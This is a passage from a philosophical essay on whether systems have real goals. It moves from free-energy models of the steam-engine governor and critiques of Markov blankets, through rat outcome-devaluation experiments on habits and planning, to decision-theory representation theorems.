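$$F=\tfrac12\left[\pi_z(\psi-\mu)^2+\pi_w\alpha^2(\mu-\psi_0)^2\right],$$

where $\pi_z$ and $\pi_w$ are the precisions of the two parts of the model. The first term measures how far the observation is from the estimate, and the second how far the estimate is from the expected angle. The agent can reduce $F$ by changing its estimate, which counts as perception, or by using the valve to change the angle, which counts as action.

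Baltieri and colleagues then assumed that $\alpha$ is very large. As with the mouse that predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees, the estimate hardly moves. If the arms are at 50 degrees, the expected angle is 45, and the second weight is 99 times the first, the best estimate is 45.05 degrees. That leaves action as the only way to remove the error. (With a small $\alpha$, the agent would track the angle and do nothing about it.) They also chose the remaining constants to match those of the engine, and obtained

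$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=-\frac{k\sin\psi_0}{I}\,(\psi-\psi_0),$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of the flywheel and $I$ measures its resistance to changes in speed. This is the equation that engineers already used for an engine running near its steady speed.

Despite the striking match, Baltieri and colleagues don't conclude that the governor contains a model. In their view, the noise terms express an observer's uncertainty and the large $\alpha$ is an observer's assumption, so looking for either inside the machine is a category mistake. We could also describe electrons as calculating the distance between them and applying the right force, but this would be a confusing way to explain electricity. Baltieri and colleagues add that one could equally treat the *engine* as the agent, acting to control what it observes of the governor.

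In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) say that, from an observer's perspective, the governor *is* a model of its environment but doesn't *have* one. They think we have reason to say a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. Baltieri's description of the governor yields no such predictions, because it leads back to the engineers' own equation.

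### From random motion to apparent inference

The free energy principle is supposed to explain why so many systems can be described this way. Its derivation has four steps, none of which refers to a purpose.

The first step is to consider a system that changes partly at random but has a *steady state*, which means that the probability of finding it in each condition no longer changes. Take the marble in the bowl of syrup, and suppose small random knocks keep moving it about. Its average drift at a distance $x$ from the bottom is $-cx$. After a while, its position follows a bell curve with variance $D/c$, where $D$ is the strength of the knocks. The surprisal of a position is then $cx^2/2D$ plus a constant, and so

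$$-D\,\frac{d}{dx}\bigl[-\ln p(x)\bigr]=-cx.$$

The marble therefore drifts toward less surprising positions. But a position is unsurprising here only because the marble is often there, and it is often there because it drifts that way. Friston and six colleagues themselves describe the principle as almost tautological in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022). (A system with several variables can also circulate around its most likely state, and this part of its motion leaves the surprisal unchanged.)

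The second step separates the inside of the system from the outside. Between them are *sensory* variables, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active* variables, through which the inside affects the outside. Together these form a *Markov blanket* if, once we know their values $b$, the internal variables $i$ tell us nothing more about the external variables $e$:

$$p(i,e\mid b)=p(i\mid b)\,p(e\mid b).$$

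A standard example is a cell, with its membrane as the blanket.

The third step links internal states to external ones. Each state of the blanket has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. If we can pair these, we can treat each internal state as representing a probability distribution $q(e)$ centred on the paired external state. In this sense, the inside of a system "encodes beliefs" about the outside.

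The last step concerns how these apparent beliefs change. The system's *variational free energy* is

$$F=-\ln p(b)+\sum_e q(e)\ln\frac{q(e)}{p(e\mid b)}.$$

(For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum.) The first part is the surprisal of the blanket's state. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the apparent beliefs and the true probabilities. If the internal states change in a way that reduces $F$, they change as they would if the system were doing approximate Bayesian inference, which means revising probabilities based on evidence. If the active states also reduce $F$, the system seems to act to make its observations less surprising.

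On this reading, the states a system usually occupies serve as its preferences. We should be cautious about this, because an insomniac is usually awake at three in the morning but would rather be asleep.

### Gaps in the derivation

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai examined the version that Friston published in 2013. They noticed that he and his colleagues had used two definitions of a Markov blanket in different works. One requires the inside and outside to affect each other only through what lies between them. The other is the condition on probabilities above. Biehl and colleagues used examples with four variables to prove that neither definition implies the other.

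An unheated room shows how a boundary can be a Markov blanket in the first sense but not the second. Suppose the room exchanges heat with the outdoors only through one wall, which is now at 10 degrees. If the room is at 15 degrees, the wall has probably been warmer and is cooling down, so the outdoors is probably colder than 10 degrees. If the room is at 5 degrees, the outdoors is probably warmer than 10 degrees. We can therefore learn something about the weather from the room's temperature that we can't learn from the wall's present temperature. So the wall isn't a Markov blanket in the second sense, even though all the heat passes through it.

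Some later versions of the derivation rule out most circulating motion between the four groups of variables. Biehl and colleagues showed that, combined with the first definition, this prevents the sensory variables from directly affecting the internal ones, and the active variables from directly affecting the external ones. In an animal, this would mean that the eyes could affect the brain only through the muscles, and the muscles could affect the world only through the eyes.

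The central step of the 2013 argument also fails, because a quantity can have a gradient of zero at any value. Friston had argued that the gap between the system's apparent beliefs and the true probabilities has a gradient of zero, so the gap must be at its minimum and the beliefs must be correct. In one of Biehl's examples, the gradient is zero everywhere, yet the gap can be arbitrarily large. In others, no suitable set of beliefs exists.

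Newer versions assign the beliefs to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket, instead of the actual one. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal that their critique doesn't refute, but they point out that the most likely state depends only on the blanket. We can work out the room's most likely temperature from the wall alone, so it is hard to see why the room, rather than the wall, should count as having a belief about the weather.

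Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems meet the conditions of the newer versions. They studied some of the simplest candidates, linear systems with weak connections between their parts. The pairing of internal and external states was easy to achieve and didn't need a Markov blanket. It also works in both directions, so the same reasoning would attribute beliefs about the room to the weather. Exact Markov blankets, however, appeared only for special combinations of connection strengths. Ruling out the circulating motion was harder still, because it required neighbouring parts of the loop to influence each other equally, which isn't the case when sunlight reaches a woman's eyes, since her eyes don't affect the sun.

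Even for the systems that qualify, the derivation describes only how a system moves *on average*, over all the occasions when its blanket is in a given state, and this can differ from how the system actually moves. A pendulum passes its lowest point moving left half the time and right the other half, so its average velocity there is zero, although it never stops there. In one of Aguilera's examples, the system spirals in toward a resting point while the average motion points away from it.

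### Averages, paths and boundaries

Friston and his colleagues had by then written that the interpretation as inference emerges "only in expectation", or on average. Aguilera and colleagues reply that the principle is then of little use for understanding any particular system. Knowing that a population maximises its fitness on average wouldn't let us predict what one of its members will do next.

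Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, respond that Aguilera's group found a real ambiguity in the equations for the most likely state, but misinterpreted how surprisal relates to free energy. They also credit the critique with helping everyone understand the principle better.

In 2022 Friston and others restated the principle in terms of *paths*, which are whole histories rather than states at a moment. Given the history of the blanket, the history of the inside must now be independent of the history of the outside. The unheated room meets this condition, because once we know the wall's temperature throughout the day, we learn nothing more about the weather from the room's temperature. The path version seems to be an improvement, but if more systems satisfy the principle, satisfying it is weaker evidence that a system has an aim.

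Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s for a set of variables in a statistical model. Suppose that in a doctor's model, infection causes fever and fever causes sweating. Fever is then the blanket around sweating, because once the doctor knows the patient's temperature, she learns nothing more about the infection from the sweating. If she adds the heat of the room to the model as another cause of sweating, the blanket grows to include it, even though the patient hasn't changed.

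In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) call these *Pearl blankets* and contrast them with *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be real boundaries, such as the one between an organism and its environment. They argue that researchers have evidence for Pearl blankets but often draw conclusions that only Friston blankets would support, which requires strong further assumptions.

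Seth and colleagues think the contrast is too sharp. A biologist can start with a statistical blanket and add details, such as how a cell produces its own membrane, until her model describes a real boundary. This approach is sensible, but most of the evidence that the boundary is real then comes from the facts about the membrane.

### What "as if" allows

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston defends the phrase "as if", which is common in this literature, and uses it to mean a mathematical equivalence. An astronomer calculating the moon's orbit can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. That description is exact at that scale, though someone landing there would need to know about the craters. Friston argues that the activity of large groups of neurons is likewise exactly equivalent to inference, and that this permits a teleological reading of any brain.

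However, because the two descriptions are equivalent, either can replace the other. The principle of least action gave us no reason to credit a thrown ball with an aim. Friston and his six colleagues also compare the free energy principle to it, and add that no experiment could refute the free energy principle as mathematics. Experiments can test whether it applies to a particular kind of thing. If it does, we can use the inference description to simulate the thing's behaviour, but we haven't yet found a goal that the other description left out.

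McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, are more cautious about "as if" agents. They think it is worth explaining in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent, but leave open whether a true agent needs something more.

### Looking further ahead

Some defenders of the principle agree that a person has a kind of goal that a cooling cup of tea lacks. They propose grading systems by *temporal depth*, how far into the future a system's model reaches. The tea is end-directed in a basic sense because it approaches room temperature, but its rate of cooling depends only on the present temperature difference. A woman who adds cold milk has a model of what the tea will be like with and without it. She can therefore minimise *expected* free energy, the score the mouse used to compare its plans. Natural selection is like the tea, because it acts on existing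 organisms and doesn't compare imagined ones.

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, had already graded living things by the kind of generative model they have. They were responding to accounts of cognition so broad that even bacteria would count as cognitive.

Temporal depth is a better criterion than stability because, like the ordering proposal, it requires a model of states that may never occur. It also ranks the governor low, which seems right. But depth alone would rank a heating controller that starts the boiler at five to warm the house by seven above a toddler grabbing a biscuit, because the controller acts two hours ahead and the toddler may look only a second ahead. That ranking is odd, since the toddler clearly wants the biscuit and it isn't obvious that the controller wants anything.

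We also need to know that a system has a model before we can measure the model's depth. An observer who can write a shallow model for the governor could presumably write a deeper one that fits just as well.

### Another loom

In Baltieri's description, the governor's goal is the angle $\psi_0$, but this angle depends on the load. When the weaver connects another loom, the arms settle at 40 degrees instead of 45, so in this description the governor now "predicts" 40, even though nobody has adjusted it.

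This makes it very hard for the governor to fail. If the mill's owner wanted 65 turns a minute and gets 62, he has some reason to complain, but under this description the arms are at exactly the angle the governor predicted. The goal moves to wherever the arms settle, which makes it much like the ranking that an observer worked out from the path of a stone.

So Baltieri's equations describe the governor, but they don't show that it has a goal. The governor may still be goal-directed in the modest sense that the torpedo is, since it too works by feedback, but that was clear without calculating its free energy.

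Brains may well contain predictions and preferences, but the good fit of a free-energy model is weak evidence for them, because the model also fits the governor well. Experimenters would have much better evidence if they found a state inside an animal that stood for an outcome, changed how much the animal valued that outcome, and saw its behaviour change to match.

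## Evidence for represented goals: the rat and the lever

Psychologists have been trying something close to this with rats since about 1980, although they mostly infer the inner state from behaviour instead of finding it in the brain. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. The natural explanation is that the rat wants a pellet and knows that pressing will bring one, but for much of the twentieth century most psychologists preferred a simpler one, Edward Thorndike's *law of effect*. Each pellet strengthens a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing it, until the sight alone sets off the movement. On this theory, nothing in the rat represents food while it presses.

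Edward Tolman disagreed and argued in the 1930s that rats expect particular outcomes. Both theories predict that a trained rat will press the lever, so watching it press doesn't help us choose between them. Nelson (2006) recounts in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that the two sides made little progress until experimenters found a way to change how much the rat valued the food.

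### Spoiling the food

The method, *outcome devaluation*, has three stages.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets.
2. With no lever available, the rat eats some pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few such pairings it goes off the pellets.
3. The rat gets the lever back, and the experimenter counts how often it presses. Pressing now delivers nothing.

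No food comes in the last stage, so pressing has never had a nasty result. If each press still produced a pellet, the rat could learn to stop simply because pressing brought something disgusting. Instead, the rat learned at one time that pressing brings pellets, and at another that pellets are disgusting. If it now presses less, it has combined these two facts, and all they have in common is the pellet. So some state of the rat that stands for the pellet must be helping to control its paw. A bare connection between lever and movement couldn't produce the drop in pressing, because nothing has happened to weaken that connection.

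If the rat dislikes pellets but still presses as much as before, this suggests that the lever sets off the movement directly. Psychologists call this a *habit*. They reserve "goal-directed" for pressing that depends on the outcome, a narrower use that would exclude the torpedo.

Sickness might also reduce pressing in other ways, for instance by making a rat wary of the whole box. To control for this, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave rats two foods, one produced by pressing and the other delivered whatever the rat did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had pressed for and a control group an aversion to the free food. In the test without food, the first group pressed less than the controls. The result was the same in an experiment where the two foods came on separate days and in another where they alternated within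 each session. A later test, in which pressing produced food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

A 1996 experiment is evidence against the idea that the rats were only avoiding the lever, which they had seen just before so many pellets. Dickinson and others trained rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the opposite way for another. When the rats no longer wanted one of the foods, they pushed less in the direction that earned it. Avoiding the pole can't explain this, since both movements required going up to it.

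These experiments leave open exactly what the inner state represents. Illness makes rats averse to a taste, so the state might represent the taste rather than the pellet. The state probably doesn't represent only calories, because rats that have eaten their fill of one food work less for that food in particular.

### A hundred pellets or five hundred

Adams had found no drop in an experiment the year before. His rats pressed as much as the controls in the test without food. They cut down only when pressing delivered pellets again, so they had evidently learned to dislike them. In 1982 he tested whether the amount of training made the difference. He put half the rats in each group off the pellets and compared them with the other half.

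| Training | Did the rats that disliked pellets press less? |
|---|---|
| 100 pellets, one for each press | Yes |
| 500 pellets, one for each press | No |
| 100 pellets for about 500 presses, over a few days | Yes |
| The same, spread over about ten days | No |
| 100 pellets earned, and hundreds more free with the lever withdrawn | No |

So practice can turn an action into a habit, but the rats that pressed 500 times in a few days show that the number of presses isn't what matters. The rats in the bottom row pressed out of habit even though they had earned no more pellets than those in the top row.

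Dickinson suggested in 1985 that a habit develops when the animal stops experiencing a correlation between how often it acts and how much reward it gets. A rat that is new to the lever presses at an uneven rate, so it gets more food at times when it presses more. A practised rat presses at a steady rate and gets food at a steady rate, so it has little chance to notice the connection.

This fits another result that Nelson describes. Dickinson and two colleagues rewarded some rats after a set number of presses, so that faster pressing brought more food. They rewarded others for the next press after a set time, so that faster pressing brought hardly any more. After equally brief training, only the rats that could earn more by pressing faster were sensitive to devaluation. The same idea may also explain why rats that work for two different foods in two different ways can stay sensitive even after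 long training, since they keep seeing that the food they get depends on what they do.

People have habits of this kind too. Nelson quotes a man who set out to fetch his car, passed through the back porch, and stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket. He wasn't planning to garden, so the porch alone seems to have prompted him to put them on.

A rat that presses a lever out of habit may still know what the lever does. When Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily switched off part of the frontal cortex in heavily trained rats, the rats' lever pressing became sensitive to the food's value again. The rats must already have had a representation of the outcome but, like the shopper whom a fire alarm drives past the bakery, they weren't acting because of it.

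### Does pressing bring the food?

A rat could associate the lever with pellets without representing that its own pressing causes them to arrive. Dickinson therefore counts an action as goal-directed only if it depends both on whether the animal currently values the outcome and on whether the action produces that outcome.

In 1998, Dickinson and three colleagues tested whether rats were sensitive to the effects of their actions. The rats first pressed two levers for pellets, earning either 120 or 360 on each. Sugar water then began to arrive about every 30 seconds without pressing. Both levers still delivered pellets, but pressing one of them also delayed the sugar water. The rats trained with 120 pellets per lever pressed that lever less than the other. Those trained with 360 pressed both equally, and so kept delaying the sugar water. If the sugar water had merely distracted the rats or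 filled them up, it would have affected their pressing on both levers equally.

On its own, the sugar experiment is weaker evidence of a represented goal than devaluation, because the sugar was present during the test. A rat that knew nothing about causes might gradually press a lever less if pressing it was regularly followed by a long wait. The two kinds of experiment are more convincing together, because devaluation changes only what the rat wants and the sugar experiment changes only what the lever does.

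This is a problem for theories that try to explain behaviour by predictions alone. According to Yon and colleagues, such a theory implies that a hungry rat presses the lever because it expects not to be hungry and therefore expects itself to press. They prefer models in which one association links pressing to pellets and another links pellets to their value. We would expect two separate associations if experimenters can alter either without the other.

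### Tasting the food again

Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let some of them eat until they were full. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reports that in a test without food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. Once pressing produced food they could taste, the full rats stopped after a few trials. Balleine also trained rats that weren't hungry and tested them when they were. *Animal emotion* reports that becoming hungry changed how much these rats pressed only if they had already eaten the new food while hungry.

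An animal has to learn what a food is worth in a given state, such as hunger, by eating it in that state. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) call this *incentive learning* in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*. A full rat that has only eaten pellets when hungry still treats them as worth working for.

Illness can work the same way. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson gave thirsty rats a single session of pressing a lever for sugar water and then made them sick once. In a later test, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again since being sick. Similarly, a woman who falls ill hours after eating oysters for the first time may order them again the next week and discover at the first mouthful that she can't stand them.

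A rat that keeps pressing as before may therefore be acting out of habit, or it may be pursuing the food based on an outdated value. Letting the rat taste the food before the test helps distinguish these possibilities, and rats usually do taste it when food is repeatedly paired with illness.

Robert Rescorla found that some rats didn't need to taste the food again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, thought the difference depended on how close the action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to do two things in order for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half got the injection immediately afterwards and half six hours later, too late to link the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately did the final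 action less than the others, but did the earlier one just as much. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the earlier action as well.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that the last step is controlled by a learned association between the food and its surroundings, which illness affects directly. The earlier steps depend on the value the rat has learned by tasting the food. Rescorla's rats didn't have to push open a panel to reach the food, so his lever was closer to the last step than Balleine's.

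Through incentive learning, a rat can learn where an outcome belongs in its ranking. Natural selection may only have made eating feel good in some bodily states and bad in others, with each rat learning which foods have that effect. It needn't have given rats a high value for pellets, or even for food. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, propose that a rat links the taste and smell of a food to the emotional response it has while eating. They also describe rat pups that, when deprived of food, looked for it only if they had eaten while deprived before.

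A ranking that an animal learns in this way can be mistaken. The full rat ranks pellets above doing nothing, but would refuse them if they came. The value it gives pellets is therefore a little like a belief, because it should change when experience shows that pellets are no longer good. But that value also moves the rat to press the lever, which a belief about how pellets taste wouldn't do alone.

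Outcomes can also seem to become valuable by association. Rigoli describes rats that learned that a light came before sugar water. The rats then came to dislike the sugar water because it made them ill, but they still pressed a new lever that only turned on the light. Rigoli takes this to show that the light had become valuable in itself. That may be right, but the light could instead have strengthened a habit of pressing without the rats representing it as a goal. To find out, an experimenter would have to make the light itself unattractive and see whether the rats stopped pressing.

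### Planning and stored values

Reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward and punishment, makes the contrast between goals and habits precise. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) matches goal-directed action with *model-based* control, in which the animal uses a model of what each action leads to and how good the result would be. The paper matches habit with *model-free* control, in which the animal stores a value for each action and doesn't consider what the action will lead to.

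Suppose a rat has two levers. The left one gives a pellet 80 per cent of the time, the right one gives sugar water 50 per cent of the time, and each food is worth 10 to the rat. An experimenter then makes the pellets disgusting, so they are worth −5.

| | Left lever | Right lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, before | $0.8\times10=8$ | $0.5\times10=5$ | left |
| Planning, after | $0.8\times(-5)=-4$ | $0.5\times10=5$ | right |
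| Stored values, before | 8 | 5 | left |
| Stored values, after | 8 | 5 | left |

The planning rat switches levers at once. The rat with stored values doesn't, because it changes the value $Q$ of a lever only after pressing it, by the rule

$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q+\alpha(r-Q),$$

where $r$ is the worth of what it has just received and $\alpha$ is how fast it learns. With $\alpha=0.1$ and no food in the test, $Q$ for the left lever falls from 8 to 7.2, then 6.5, and drops below 5 after five presses. But it falls just as fast in a rat that still loves pellets, so the two rats behave alike. If every press instead delivers a disgusting pellet, $Q$ falls to 6.7, 5.5 and 4.5, and the rat gives up on the left lever after three. Adams's heavily trained rats also pressed on until the pellets came back.

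Planning adapts quickly but takes a lot of computation when there are many steps to consider, while looking up a stored value is fast and takes little computation.

Both rats have an internal ranking that causes their behaviour. The planning rat ranks outcomes that haven't happened yet and chooses a lever because of the outcome it leads to, while the other rat ranks only the levers. By the ordering proposal, the planning rat has an aim and the other doesn't, although they behaved identically before the pellets went bad. This is the best experimental support so far for treating an ordering over modelled states as something real in an animal, because the ordering predicts a difference that an observer couldn't have inferred from the training.

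The computer models match the psychology only roughly. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* argues that we lack a coherent theory of how the two systems work and interact, and that people use the terms confusingly. For example, Thorndike's connection between lever and movement has a strength but doesn't include an estimate of how good pressing is, while a stored value does. The devaluation test can't distinguish the two because neither includes the pellet.

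### Practice in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues seemed to show that practice affects people much as it affects rats. People who had trained a little responded less for a food they no longer wanted, while those who had trained a lot kept responding as much as before.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating this. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people's responses more habitual by overtraining them. Two of these were direct attempts to reproduce Tricomi's result. In 2022 a joint experiment by four laboratories, planned and registered in advance, also found no overall effect of extra training.

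One explanation is that people do form habits but can usually override them. Robert Hardwick and his colleagues had people practise pressing a specific key for each symbol, then changed the correct key for some of the symbols. People who had to answer very quickly tended to press the old key, but with slightly more time they pressed the right one. If this explanation is correct, a person who passes a devaluation test may still have the habit but have had enough time to override it.

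The result in rats looks more secure. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press in response to each of two signals. Once they had gone off the food, they kept pressing the correct lever for each signal, as often as the controls did, until the food returned. So a habit can be quite discriminating, and choosing the correct lever isn't by itself evidence of a goal.

### How content could explain a press

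Even if the rat has a state that is about pellets, it may not be obvious that what the state is about affects what the rat does. Fred Dretske compared the problem to a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Likewise, the electrical activity in the rat's brain moves its paw, and would apparently do so whatever the activity represented.

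Dretske's answer, in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, was to separate two kinds of cause. When a woman flips a switch and the hall light comes on, her finger is the *triggering* cause. The electrician who wired the house is a *structuring* cause, because he explains why the switch turns on the light and not the oven. Dretske thought that learning does for an animal what the electrician did for the house:

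1. Some state $C$ in the rat's brain indicates that the lever is there.
2. Pressing while the lever is there brings food.
3. Because of this, learning gives $C$ control over pressing.

If $C$ had indicated a blank wall, pressing during $C$ would have brought no food, and $C$ would not have come to control the paw. What $C$ indicates therefore helps to explain why the rat presses when $C$ occurs, even though electricity moves the paw. The rest of the explanation is the rat's desire for food, a state in which getting food strengthens whatever led to it. Dretske didn't extend this account to instincts. If natural selection wired up an insect before it hatched, what its states indicate explains why insects with that wiring exist, but not why this particular insect behaves as it does.

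This is an elegant account of how content could matter, but it explains the habit better than the goal. The heavily trained rat presses because pressing in front of the lever used to bring food, as the three steps describe. The less practised rat presses less after an illness, even though no reward or punishment for pressing has rewired it. To explain that drop, we need to know how the rat's state about pellets now combines with its dislike of them.

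Dretske recognised that beliefs and desires can combine to produce untrained behaviour, and he could say that learning gave each of them its role. That seems right but incomplete. The rat's history would then explain how it came to have a state about pellets, and the present arrangement of its brain would explain what the rat does with that state. A copy of the rat made by lightning would have no such history, but it would presumably press the lever less too.

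### Chicks, spiders and strict criteria

Okasha thinks that Dickinson's criteria are too strict. He accepts that wanting and believing probably require some ability to learn, and that an animal probably couldn't work out what different actions would get it unless it could learn what its actions cause. But he thinks an animal could act on beliefs and desires without reasoning in that way.

In a 1986 experiment, Wayne Hershberger put each chick on a runway with a bowl of food that moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast. The chick could reach the food only by running away from it. The chicks mostly kept chasing the bowl, which pushed it farther away. By Dickinson's standard their running wasn't goal-directed, because it didn't change when its effects did. Yet it would be strange to say that a hungry chick running after food doesn't want the food.

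Failing the causal test is evidence against the claim that the chick runs because it knows what running will achieve, but the chick may still want the food. Similarly, a man with severe amnesia might press a lamp's switch because he wants light, even if he can't learn that someone has rewired the lamp. So it seems best to treat passing both tests as good evidence of a represented goal, and failing one as a reason to look further.

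Okasha would instead count an animal's behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and intelligent-looking that we cannot feasibly explain it without beliefs and desires. He admits that this criterion is vague. It also depends on how good we are at thinking of other explanations. We can easily miss one, as with the *Portia* spider, whose long detours turned out to follow a rule about horizontal lines.

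The rule explains the spider's route, but not why it sets out. Somebody who follows the signs to a station hasn't planned the way there, but she may still be going because she wants to catch a train. A devaluation experiment could test whether the spider sets out because it wants the prey. If it had learned to dislike one kind of prey and then saw that kind across a gap, it might not set out. If it set out as readily as ever, and followed the lines to something it wouldn't eat, the case for a represented goal would be much weaker.

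Later experiments suggest that the rule about lines may not be a complete explanation either. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson let *Portia* and related spiders look from the top of a tower at two boxes, only one of which contained prey. The spiders then had to climb down, losing sight of both boxes, and choose between two walkways. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one, even though some spiders had to walk past the wrong one to reach it. They must have retained some information from the view at the top, though it could have been a direction to head in rather than an image of the prey.

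## Preference orderings and intentions: the traveller with two equal routes

A rat that stops pressing a lever for a food it has gone off values that food less than it did, but a person's preference ordering usually covers many more outcomes. Suppose a traveller planning a week away prefers the beach to the hills and the hills to the city. Her preferences are *complete* if, for any two outcomes, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if, whenever she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.

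Her ranking doesn't show how much she prefers the beach. That starts to matter if she has to wait for a cancellation to get a beach holiday and risks ending up in the city.

### Putting numbers on a ranking

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure such gaps. Offer the traveller either the hills for certain or a lottery between the beach and the city. If the lottery makes the beach nearly certain she will take it, and if it makes the city nearly certain she will take the hills. Suppose she is indifferent when the beach has a 0.6 chance. If we give the beach a utility of 1 and the city a utility of 0, then

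$$u(\text{hills})=0.6\times1+0.4\times0=0.6.$$

These numbers also apply to lotteries she has never considered. Suppose one lottery gives her an even chance of the hills or the city, and a second gives a 0.35 chance of the beach and otherwise the city. The hills are as good to her as a 0.6 chance of the beach, so an even chance of the hills is as good as a 0.3 chance of the beach, and she should take the second lottery. The proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works in much the same way, by replacing every prospect with an equally good lottery between the best outcome and the worst.

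The theorem needs two conditions besides completeness and transitivity. *Continuity* requires that an indifference point like the 0.6 always exists, so that no outcome is infinitely better than another. *Independence* requires that if she prefers one prospect to another, she still does when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect. If her preferences meet all four conditions, we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Utilities of 70, 50 and 20 would do equally well, because $0.6\times70+0.4\times20=50$. Since the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that she likes one place exactly twice as much as another.

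Real people often violate independence. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that 80 per cent of respondents preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to a 0.8 chance of 4,000. But 65 per cent preferred a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000, which is the same choice with both chances divided by four. No assignment of utilities is consistent with both preferences.

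Nobody tells a real traveller the chances, either. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with *acts*, whose results depend on how the world turns out. Booking an island hotel, for example, gets her the beach if the ferry runs and a week in the port city if the crew is on strike. If she is indifferent between booking it and going to the hills, she must think the ferry has a 0.6 chance of running. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts meet his conditions, they determine both her utilities and her probabilities, which stand for her beliefs. McGregor and colleagues note a third theorem, by Ethan Bolker, in which the agent ranks propositions such as "I spend the week at the beach". Of the three, this is the closest to the ordering proposal, in which the traveller ranks states that she models.

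### Reading a mind from its choices

Perhaps the traveller has this ordering and not another, as a matter of physical fact, because of the choices she makes or would make. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how choices might reveal beliefs and desires together. He started from something the chooser doesn't care about in itself, such as how a coin lands in another town. Suppose the traveller prefers the beach to the city, but doesn't mind whether she gets the beach on heads and the city on tails or the other way round. She must then think heads and tails equally likely. We can now use bets on the coin to measure her utilities, and then use those utilities and her other bets to work out how likely she thinks anything else is.

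This ingenious method assumes that a beach is worth the same to her whatever else happens. Suppose a running ferry brings crowds, so that the beach is then worth only 0.75. If she is still indifferent between the island and the hills, she must think the ferry has a 0.8 chance of running, because $0.8\times0.75=0.6$. If everything she might get during a strike also matters twice as much to her, all her other choices stay the same, so two people with different beliefs and values could make the same choices.

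In 1974, David Lewis took up the general problem of how to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants, given every physical fact about him. Karl's choices alone can't settle this, because a strange desire combined with a strange belief can explain the same choice as an ordinary desire and belief. Junker and colleagues quote Lewis's later remark that "Any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief). Lewis therefore added a principle of charity. As far as possible, we should credit Karl with beliefs that his evidence supports and desires that make sense for somebody with his life. By this principle, we should interpret the traveller as wanting a week by the sea, rather than as wanting mud and believing that beaches are made of it.

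A naturalist may object that "make sense" is the kind of phrase she hoped to explain. Lewis could answer that charity is part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire", much as a list of duties is part of what we mean by "treasurer". He could add that whether some state of Karl's fits the description is a physical question. This answer seems right but incomplete, because someone still has to write the description without using words like "reasonable", and Lewis's principles don't do that.

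### Could utilities be causes?

A set of utilities may fit all her choices without causing them. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed this by building a rival description. Wherever the usual theory gives a degree of belief $p$, his gives $9p+1$, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. For each option, the agent subtracts 1 from each degree of belief, multiplies by the utility, and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total, rather than the one with the highest average utility. The total for the island is $(6.4-1)\times1+(4.6-1)\times0=5.4$, and for the hills it is $(10-1)\times0.6=5.4$, so she is still indifferent. The two descriptions also agree on every other choice she makes.

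Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that representation theorems can't tell us what beliefs and utilities are, or show that we ought to maximise expected utility. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, makes the narrower point that nothing in a theorem guarantees that the probabilities we construct from somebody's preferences match how confident she is. Many economists would not be troubled by this. Milton Friedman compared people who choose well to a billiards player who makes excellent shots *as if* he knew geometry.

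A realist can accept all of this and treat the theorems as a way to measure utilities, not define them. She can also say that Zynda's rival description only changes the units. Temperature would still be real if we wrote it on a peculiar scale and adjusted the laws of physics to match. This seems a good reply to Zynda's example but not to the crowded beach, where the two descriptions differ on what the traveller expects. To decide between descriptions like these, we would have to find the states that produce the traveller's choices.

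### Monkeys and juice

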